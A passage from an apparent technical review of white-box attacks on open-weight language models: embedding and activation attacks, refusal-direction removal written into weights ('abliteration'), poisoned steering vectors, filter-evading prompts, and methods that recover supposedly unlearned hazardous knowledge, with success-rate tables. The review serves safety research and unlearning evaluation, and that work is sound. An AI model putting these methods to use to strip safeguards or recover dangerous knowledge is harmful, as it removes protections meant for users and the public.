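Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise free vectors as Schwinn and colleagues did, but add a penalty for moving away from the average token embedding ē:

Loss = L(e) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Most token embeddings lie close to this average, so the penalty keeps the vectors near those of real tokens. In practice, the attack shrinks the vectors slightly at every step, which has nearly the same effect because the average is close to zero. At the end, it converts each vector to its nearest token.

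Chacko and colleagues tested the attack on 200 requests from four benchmarks. By the stricter of their two scoring thresholds, it succeeded on 31.5% of requests for Llama 2, compared with 7% for PGD, 10% for GCG and 18% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The attack also scored highest on Vicuna and Mistral, and tied with GCG on Falcon and MPT. Chacko and colleagues report that it was about a hundred times faster than GCG.

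Schwinn and colleagues' vectors scored 5% on Llama 2 in this comparison, presumably after conversion to their nearest tokens. If so, the penalty made conversion about six times as likely to succeed, though it still failed on more than two thirds of requests.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, return to weights on the simplex but avoid the simplex projection. They multiply each weight by a positive factor and divide by the total:

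xⱼ ← xⱼ · exp(−ηGⱼ) / Σᵥ xᵥ · exp(−ηGᵥ)

Here G is the gradient and η is the step size. The new weights are always positive and add up to 1. In the three-token example, the same gradient step would turn (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) into about (0.53, 0.36, 0.11), whereas the simplex projection gave (0.7, 0.3, 0).

C keeps some weight because multiplying by a positive factor never produces an exact zero. Biswas and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that favour concentrated weights. They also prove that the basic update converges if the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth enough. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, which uses the Adam optimiser. The proof also applies only to the relaxed problem, so it doesn't guarantee that the final text will work.

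Biswas and colleagues report that their method has higher success rates than GCG, PGD and snapped soft prompts on five open-weight models. No public code for PGD was available, so they wrote their own version, which may score lower than the original.

### Optimising for harm instead of an opening

The attacks so far all search for text that makes an affirmative opening likely. Geisler and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on Google's Gemma that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. A better search for the same opening would not have solved that problem.

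Their solution borrows from REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The attack generates several replies yᵢ to the current prompt x, and a judge model gives each a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is. The attack then changes the prompt in the direction

Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average reward of the other replies. If two replies score 0.9 and 0.1, their multipliers are 0.8 and −0.8. The attack makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, however either of them begins.

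Early in an attack, a safety-trained model may give no harmful replies to learn from. The method therefore adds the usual affirmative target to the replies it learns from, which also include the model's most likely reply, a random one and the most harmful one so far.

Geisler and colleagues added this objective to GCG and PGD and tested both on 200 HarmBench requests. They scored one reply per request, the one the model produces by always picking the likeliest token:

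| Model | GCG, affirmative target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With an affirmative target, neither search method was clearly better. PGD did much better than GCG on Llama 3 but much worse on Llama 2, even though it controlled 50 tokens and GCG only 20.

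The new objective raised the success rate in every case and more than doubled GCG's on Llama 3. The number of adversarial tokens stayed the same, so the affirmative target must have been limiting the text attacks. Some of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, since GCG used the same judge for its rewards and its final score. But PGD also improved with a different judge for its rewards, and Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies.

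The objective mattered most when GCG chose among candidate swaps. When Geisler and colleagues used REINFORCE for that choice, even randomly proposed swaps did much better than standard GCG on Llama 3. Gradients from the affirmative target were also good enough for proposing swaps, as long as GCG used REINFORCE to choose among them.

Generating and judging replies takes a lot of compute. In one comparison, the new objective made each step take about 9 times as long for GCG and 33 times as long for PGD. Attacks using the new objective still generally achieved more than standard GCG in the same running time.

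The best of these text attacks broke Llama 2 on only 56% of requests. Embedding attacks broke it on 100%, but that figure counts the best of 20 replies, so comparing the two overstates the difference between vectors and text.

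## Changing activations inside the model

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can also change its activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. An embedding attack changes only the input, so its effect has to carry through every layer, while an activation attack can directly change the layers where the model already responds differently to harmful and harmless requests. The attacker can also repeat the change at every layer and for every token of the reply, so that later layers can't restore what was removed.

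In most chat models, a layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer then adds the output of two components: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. An activation attack has the general form

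xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ ← xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + δᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at position i on its way into layer l, and δᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the attacker's change. At the first layer, this is an embedding attack.

One way to choose δ is to optimise it by gradient descent for a given request, usually under a norm bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Without the bound, the change could grow large enough to garble the reply. The gradient directions that Gu and colleagues tested at a fixed size are similar to these optimised perturbations. Latent adversarial training uses optimised perturbations to make models more robust.

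An attacker can also add the same steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation on every request, so that δ = αv. The third option is projection, which removes the part of the activation x that lies along a chosen direction. If r̂ is the unit vector in that direction, then δ = −(r̂ · x) r̂. The direction stays the same for every request, but the size of the change depends on x.

### A single direction for refusal

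Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a suitable direction without any gradient descent. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one mean from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's request, which gave many candidate vectors. On separate instructions, they chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability of openings such as "I cannot". The chosen vector also had to cause refusals of harmless requests when added, and leave the model's predictions on those requests nearly unchanged when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removal might simply stop the model from writing the word "I".

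Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request has the activation x = (6, 3), its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Projection gives

x − 6r̂ = (6, 3) − (3.6, 4.8) = (2.4, −1.8)

The result is perpendicular to r̂. In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the other 4,095 dimensions are unchanged, so the model can still process the request.

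Subtracting r as a steering vector would also work, moving the harmful mean exactly onto the harmless one. But it would move a typical harmless request from (2, 1) to (−1, −3), a distance of 5, while projection would move it by 2. Arditi and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally good at preventing refusal, but subtraction did more damage. On harmless replies that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had written itself, the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.118 to 0.126 with projection and to 0.460 with subtraction.

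Researchers tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction at all layers and token positions sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in every model. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

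On 159 HarmBench requests, success depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before the conversation:

| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
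| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

GCG optimised a new suffix for each request, whereas this method used the same direction for all of them. An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the middle column is the more realistic measure of the risk. The first column shows that with Llama 2's default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the model rarely gave harmful answers even with the direction removed. Some of its safe behaviour must therefore come from something other than the direction. The wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain this, because the same prompt barely protected the edited Qwen models.

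The edit had little effect on general ability. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percentage point on average, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and conspiracy theories. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. None of these tests measures whether the models give correct answers to the requests they previously refused.

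Text attacks seem to act on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one GCG suffix that worked on many requests to the smallest Qwen model. The suffix reduced the activations' component along r̂ to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This evidence comes from one suffix and one model, but it suggests that text can sometimes suppress the direction that projection removes directly.

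### Writing the edit into the weights

Projection doesn't require special software each time the model runs. Let W be a matrix whose output joins the residual stream. The permanent version of the edit is

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This applies the two-dimensional calculation above to every column of W, so a column (6, 3) becomes (2.4, −1.8). If t is the input to the matrix, the stream changes from x to x + Wt. Projecting that sum gives

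(x − r̂ r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂ r̂ᵀW) t

If earlier edits have already removed r̂ from x, the first bracket is x, and the result is x + W′t. Editing the embedding table, every attention and MLP output matrix, and any biases therefore has exactly the same effect as projecting the activations at every step.

The distinction between activation attacks and weight attacks then matters little in practice. The edited model is an ordinary set of files that anyone can share, and its users only have to type a request. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. Unlike most fine-tuning attacks, their method needs no harmful answers as training data. Practitioners call the technique abliteration and have published many edited models. Researchers also use direction removal to test whether unlearned knowledge is still in a model.

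The equivalence fails for some newer designs. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that recent Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. If the rescaling doubles the second number, the output (2.4, −1.8), which has no component along r̂, becomes (2.4, −3.6), which does. Correcting for this cut Gemma-4-31B's remaining refusals by 19.9 percentage points but also lowered its average ability by 21.4 points.

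### Steering vectors as attacks

Steering vectors also have ordinary uses, such as making a model write in bullet points. People compute them from pairs of contrasting examples and share both the vectors and the examples. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, changes an activation's component along the unit refusal direction r̂ by α(r̂ · v). If this change is negative, a vector made for another purpose can weaken refusal.

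An attacker can deliberately make a steering vector suppress refusal of harmful requests by tampering with the shared examples used to compute it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes such an attack, in which the vector still has its advertised effect on harmless requests. A user who trusts the downloaded examples will not detect the attack by recomputing the vector from them, because the tampering is in the examples.

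Steering vectors can weaken a model's safety even when no one has tampered with them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the vectors changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, with larger effects in larger models, and traced this to the vectors' interference with refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors only partly restored safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead uses optimisation to learn which direction to remove, with the aim of preserving both safety and the vector's intended effect.

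### Several directions and cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They kept the model frozen and searched for a direction r by gradient descent on

L = λ₁L_removal + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain

The first term is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is absent. The second is low if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests, and the third penalises changes to its normal replies when r is absent. The weights λ balance the three terms. Projecting out the resulting directions prevented refusal about as well as projecting out the difference in means, with a 40% smaller loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA on average.

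They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0

of N perpendicular vectors b. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between two arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, though larger Qwen models tolerated more dimensions.

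Two perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Removing one in an early layer can change how strongly later activations point along the other, because the layers in between are non-linear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately passed and that prevented refusal far more often than random ones. On the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these directions together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

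These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because removing one direction can stop most refusals even if others also contribute. The independent directions became weaker as the search went on, and Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all on the same targets, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have missed other mechanisms. Text input can affect at least one of the new directions, since GCG suffixes optimised partly to suppress it succeeded on 36% of requests.

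Part of the disagreement is about what counts as refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, incomplete and impossible requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the refusals differed mainly in style.

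Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction largely ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests with other problems, such as being incomplete or impossible. This fits poorly with another of their tests, in which removing the safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals across all eleven kinds of request, although six of those kinds concern safety or content rules. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 70% to 87%.

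### Direction removal on newer models

Young compared older and newer releases from four model families, using an open-source tool. The tool tries 100 versions of each edit and keeps the best of those that barely change harmless replies. The table shows the share of 972 harmful requests that each model still refused, according to an automatic judge. MPOA adjusts the direction and the edit to limit side effects, and SOM removes four directions at once. ARA optimises each matrix, without using a direction, so that its outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones.

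| Model | No edit | Difference in means | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
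| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The plain difference-in-means edit failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, but ARA removed nearly all of the model's refusals, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to others. In six of the eight models, removing four directions left more refusals than removing MPOA's single direction. Even if refusal involves several directions, an attacker may not have to remove them all.

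Each edit in the table comes from a single search, and repeated searches on smaller models gave results that varied by about nine percentage points. Edits made with more effort can also work better. A publicly shared edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the requests and lost almost no ability.

### Borrowing activations from a harmless prompt

Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Surgery*, need neither a general direction nor gradient descent. For each forbidden request, they wrote a harmless twin that differs in as few words as possible, such as "How to make a book?" for "How to make a [forbidden item]?". The attack runs both prompts and compares their activations at the last token. Wherever a number h in the forbidden request's activation differs from its counterpart t in the twin's by more than a threshold τ, the attack replaces it:

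h ← (1 − γ)t + γh

With τ = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, a value of 3.0 whose counterpart is 1.0 becomes 1.4, while a value of 1.5 with the same counterpart stays the same. A higher γ keeps more of the original activation. The attack edits one layer, computes the next from the edited activation, and then edits that one. The other positions still contain the original request, so the model can access it through attention. The model answers the harmless twin instead if the attack replaces too much, and refuses if it replaces too little.

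Jenny and colleagues tested 32 combinations of τ and γ on each of the 520 AdvBench requests, using Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1 filtered out refusals and irrelevant replies, a model ranked the rest by comparing pairs, and a person read the top three. The attack produced at least one usable answer for 32.8% of requests, compared with 7.1% without an attack. For requests about cyberattacks the rate was 39.8%, rising to 69.1% when they tried up to three twins per request. These figures count the best of many replies, while the baseline appears to count only one. However, requiring a usable answer is a much stricter test than keyword matching.

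Jenny and colleagues conclude that refusal arises in the middle layers, because the activations for a twin pair of prompts began to diverge there. The layer-by-layer evidence comes from only this pair, and the two prompts also differ in subject, so some of the divergence is unrelated to refusal. Activations also usually grow from layer to layer, so a fixed threshold tends to select more numbers in later layers. The conclusion still broadly agrees with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who chose directions from between 26% and 78% of the way through the models, although they had ruled out the last fifth of the layers.

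### Using activations to choose words

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, read a model's activations without changing them. They first average the activations of 128 harmless prompts at one layer to get a centre μ. GPT-4o-mini then suggests up to 20 replacements for each word of a forbidden request. The attack accepts a replacement if it reduces the distance

‖z(p′) − μ‖

where z(p′) is the activation for the altered prompt p′, and if a judge model finds that the prompt still has the same intent. After each pass through the prompt, the attack tests the model's reply, and it stops at the first success or after 30 passes. A published attack on the circuit-breaker defence also uses internal representations as a target.

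The result is an ordinary sentence that anyone could type, usually only slightly longer than the original. This helps it get past filters that block improbable text. Mura and colleagues built a filter that measures perplexity over every stretch of ten tokens and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. On 159 HarmBench requests to Llama 2, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 32.7% to zero, but LatentBreak's only from 10.7% to 8.2%. On Llama 3, LatentBreak succeeded on 28.3% of requests without the filter and 23.9% with it.

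Restricting the attack to synonyms weakens it somewhat. Removing the refusal direction from Llama 2, also with the default system prompt, succeeded on 22.6% of the same HarmBench requests, about twice LatentBreak's rate without the filter. LatentBreak had the higher rate on Qwen 7B, 87.4% against 79.2% for direction removal, but that comparison is unreliable because Qwen answered 43.4% of the requests without an attack in Mura and colleagues' tests and 7.0% in Arditi and colleagues' tests. Finding the words still requires access to the model's activations, and Mura and colleagues did not test whether the resulting prompts work on other models.

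## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is still there

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model to withhold it. If unlearning works, even a successful jailbreak can't recover the knowledge. Developers want this for dangerous material, and also for personal data, because data-protection laws let people demand its deletion. Embedding and activation attacks can help check whether unlearning worked, since they bypass much of the training that only changes a model's outputs.

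### Forget sets, gradient ascent and RMU

Most unlearning methods use a forget set of text covering what the model should lose and a retain set of text with examples of what it should keep. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost too much, so developers adjust the existing model.

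Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises

L_forget = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where y is the text that follows x in the forget set. This makes y less likely, but log p has no lower limit, so the method can go on pushing long after the text has become very unlikely and damage the model's other abilities. Gradient difference counters this by adding the usual training loss on the retain set, with a weight λ:

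L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Another variant instead penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average over the forget set of log σ(−β log(p / p₀))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Once p is far below p₀, the loss flattens near zero, and further training can reduce it only slightly.

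Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that works on activations, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It minimises

L_RMU = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the activation at an early layer of the model in training and h₀ is the same activation in the original model. The vector u is random but fixed, c sets its size, and α balances the two terms. Text on a forbidden topic should therefore produce the same meaningless vector at every token, while other text produces the usual activations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe the effect as flooding the residual stream with noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge. Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU as a method of suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal.

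RMU came with a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and its developers published it because earlier tests of dangerous knowledge were private and narrow. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

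### What would count as removal

A low score on the forget set doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can fail a question in one wording and answer it in another. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also ask whether unlearning holds when questions are rephrased, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and withstands attacks and relearning.

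In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider unlearning of dangerous knowledge to have failed if anyone can find even one way to recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little to do with that knowledge.

The second condition matters because a correct answer shows that unlearning left something behind only if the answer came from the model's weights. An attacker may instead have put the answer into the optimised vectors, the model may have guessed it in one of many attempts, or further training may have taught it again. A good test has to exclude these other explanations.

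### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, along with an affirmative target for each that did not contain the answer. They checked all of these by hand and scored replies by looking for the right keywords.

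Without an attack, the model often invented something plausible. When asked for the village near Hogwarts, it described a "Harry Snow" series by another author. Under attack, it named Hogsmeade. Some successful replies also contained wrong answers. One gave several wrong names for the three-headed dog before Fluffy, but counted as a success because it contained the keyword.

The original Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model two (3.6%). The best attack reached 17 (30.9%). Each attack ran for 100 steps, with a new reply after every step, and a question counted as answered if any reply was right:

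| Attack | Layers decoded | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last only | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual | All | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Universal | Last only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal | All | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The rows marked "all" use multi-layer decoding. Schwinn and colleagues passed every layer's activation through the language-model head and recorded the most likely token for each. They added only the last layer's token to the reply, and each earlier layer's tokens formed a separate string. A name that appears in a middle layer but not in the final output would show up in one of these strings.

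With a single universal vector, this method raised the number of correct answers from 14 to 17. The first 16 layers contributed no correct answers, and the last layer contributed the most. The method also gives the keyword many more chances to appear, because 32 layers and 100 steps produce 3,200 strings per question.

Universal attacks did better than individual ones, and fewer vectors generally did better than more. Schwinn and colleagues again blame overfitting.

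Repeated sampling did almost as well as embedding attacks. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 replies per question from the unlearned model, choosing each token at random from the ten most likely. At a temperature of 2, the best of five settings, at least one reply was right for 27.8% of questions, compared with 7.3% at a temperature of 0.1. Sampling and embedding attacks together reached 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%.

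That last comparison and the one between 30.9% and 34.5% are misleading because the original model had one attempt at each question and the unlearned model had at least 100. The original model would presumably have answered more questions with that many attempts.

The paper's appendix gives a fairer figure. Once the attack had triggered the affirmative target, a single reply was correct 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for a single reply sampled without the attack. This closed about a fifth of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, so the attack recovered some of the knowledge, but far less reliably than the headline figure suggests.

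Schwinn and colleagues ran a second test on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about authors who do not exist. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on it, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to make the model forget 1% of the material. The attack's target was always "Sure, the answer is". They measured success with ROUGE-1, which compares the words in a reply with those in the reference answer, and kept one score from all the replies to a question. (Their definition says the minimum, presumably a slip for the maximum.)

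The ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.28 to as much as 0.53 for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to 0.54 for the one unlearned with gradient difference. These figures are hard to interpret because shared phrasing raises ROUGE-1 even when the facts are wrong, and the paper gives no score for the model before unlearning or for one never trained on the forgotten authors.

### Removing directions from an RMU model

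Łucki and colleagues studied the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They also trained one version using NPO with a retain loss, and another using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, to refuse questions on the same topics. Their main test was the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a refusal or garbled reply would not be counted as ignorance.

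The original model scored 64.4%. All three protected versions scored below 30%, until Łucki and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge:

| Method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
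| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The 64.7% comes from a version of the projection that removes the refusal direction. At every layer, Łucki and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations of the original and unlearned models on questions about the forget set, and projected it out while the model ran. This eliminated RMU's whole effect on accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, stayed at about 57%.

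RMU's loss helps explain why this works. If training had reached a forget loss of zero, every forbidden token would have exactly the activation c·u, and projecting out u would leave nothing. Because the projected activations still support correct answers, RMU must have added a large common vector without erasing the rest. Łucki and colleagues found that projection at the three layers RMU had edited was enough for full recovery. Projection at only the last of these layers gave 56.7%.

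Reaching 64.7% accuracy requires the original model's activations, which an attacker may not have. Łucki and colleagues also computed directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting its activations on dangerous questions with those on Wikipedia text or MMLU questions. Accuracy then reached 52.5% or 54.6%, so more than half of the lost accuracy could be recovered without the original model. MMLU scores fell by three to five percentage points.

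Reading answers directly from the layers, much as multi-layer decoding does, recovered almost nothing from models unlearned with RMU. A tester who relied on this method would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The method reads the activations without changing them, and RMU's added vector disturbs them in every later layer.

GCG had also seemed ineffective against RMU. It tries to make an affirmative opening more likely, but this does not help because once a dangerous word triggers RMU's added vector, the vector persists through all the following tokens. Even prefilling part of a correct answer failed. Łucki and colleagues therefore optimised a prefix, placed before the question, so that the RMU model's activations matched the original model's. They used six WMDP questions for the search, and the best prefix raised accuracy across the biology test to 53.9%.

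A second text attack, designed for RMU, uses the direction to find the words that trigger the added vector. It breaks up those words with spaces and stray symbols until no token's activation points strongly along that direction. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model. Inserting the same symbols at regular intervals made little difference, so the attack depends on knowing which words trigger the vector.

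Deleting weights gives further evidence that the knowledge survived. Łucki and colleagues removed 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, chosen because they mattered for the forget set but not for general knowledge, and accuracy rose to 54.0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the tested topics, brought accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for DPO.

NPO held up best in most of these tests, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully recovered the dangerous knowledge in all three versions.

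A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without being able to explain its answers. RMU makes a model produce gibberish on forbidden topics, and sometimes even on harmless questions about bacteria. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest test scores did not always restore fluent text. An attacker who wants instructions may therefore get less out of the model than they would expect from accuracies of 53.9% or 64.7%.

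### Forcing out text the model never learned

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that optimised soft tokens, which are freely chosen vectors appended to the prompt, are too powerful for this kind of test. If they can make a model write anything, a correct answer is no evidence that the knowledge is still in the model.

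Their attack optimises one vector for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the full answer. If that fails, it keeps doubling the number of vectors, up to 16. The measure is how many vectors an answer needs. If unlearning had removed something, the model should need more vectors after unlearning than before.

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of model on TOFU. Because the authors in TOFU are fictitious, an ordinary Llama model that predates the dataset can't know anything about them and serves as a control:

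| Model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 | Vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The attack elicited the answers as easily from the model that had never seen them as from the others. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough to elicit every answer from every model.

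Chen and colleagues then removed the question and tried to make the model output random strings, with each character drawn from 94 printable symbols. One vector could make it output 150 characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors could produce more than 400, with computing time as the limit. They call these tokens in their introduction, but they counted characters in the experiment. A random string of 150 such characters contains about 980 bits, well below the roughly 4,900 bits that Kuratov and colleagues encoded in one vector for a Llama 3.1 model.

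The experiment can't show that the three kinds of model are identical. Counting vectors by doubling is a coarse measure, and the results varied so much between questions that the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. Chen and colleagues report no significant differences, but they could have missed a modest one. They also trained a classifier on the vectors to tell the models apart. It separated the never-trained model from the trained one, but its results for the unlearned models were inconclusive.

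The test they criticise is still invalid. If an attack can extract an answer from a model that never learned it, then extracting the same answer from another model doesn't show that the second model failed to forget it.

### Answers the attacker did not supply

The objection applies when the attacker optimises for the answer, but Schwinn and colleagues optimised for openings such as "Sure, the answer is". The loss did not measure whether the answer was right, so the optimisation could not write the right answer into the vectors. It could enter only through the scoring, which picked out any correct reply among many.

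Choosing one of 100 replies supplies at most 6.6 bits of information, and choosing one of the 3,200 strings from multi-layer decoding supplies at most 11.6 bits. That is enough to find a common first name by luck, but a model with no trace of the books would be very unlikely to produce "Hogsmeade" or "Aragog".

Universal attacks allow a stricter test because they can be tried on questions not used for optimisation. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised one vector on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, the attack succeeded on 28.6% of the rest with multi-layer decoding and 23.8% without it. When they used half the questions, it succeeded on 17.9% and 14.3% of the rest. These percentages appear to correspond to 12 and 10 of 42 questions in the first split and 5 and 4 of 28 in the second, so chance could explain the difference between the splits. On TOFU, ROUGE-1 on unseen questions reached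 0.52, nearly as high as on the questions used for optimisation.

A vector can't contain specific answers to questions it was never optimised on. It could still carry a general hint that the conversation is about a famous series of children's books, and that hint may have been enough for the unlearned model to answer. The facts would then still have come from the weights.

The objection doesn't apply to repeated sampling, which uses no optimised vector. Repeated sampling reached 27.8%, about as good as the results on unseen questions, which makes it the clearest evidence in the paper that the model had kept some of its knowledge. This similarity also means the results on unseen questions don't show that the vectors were needed. Chen and colleagues found that the same unlearned model revealed all the information in their test when they used its chat format and reworded the questions by hand.

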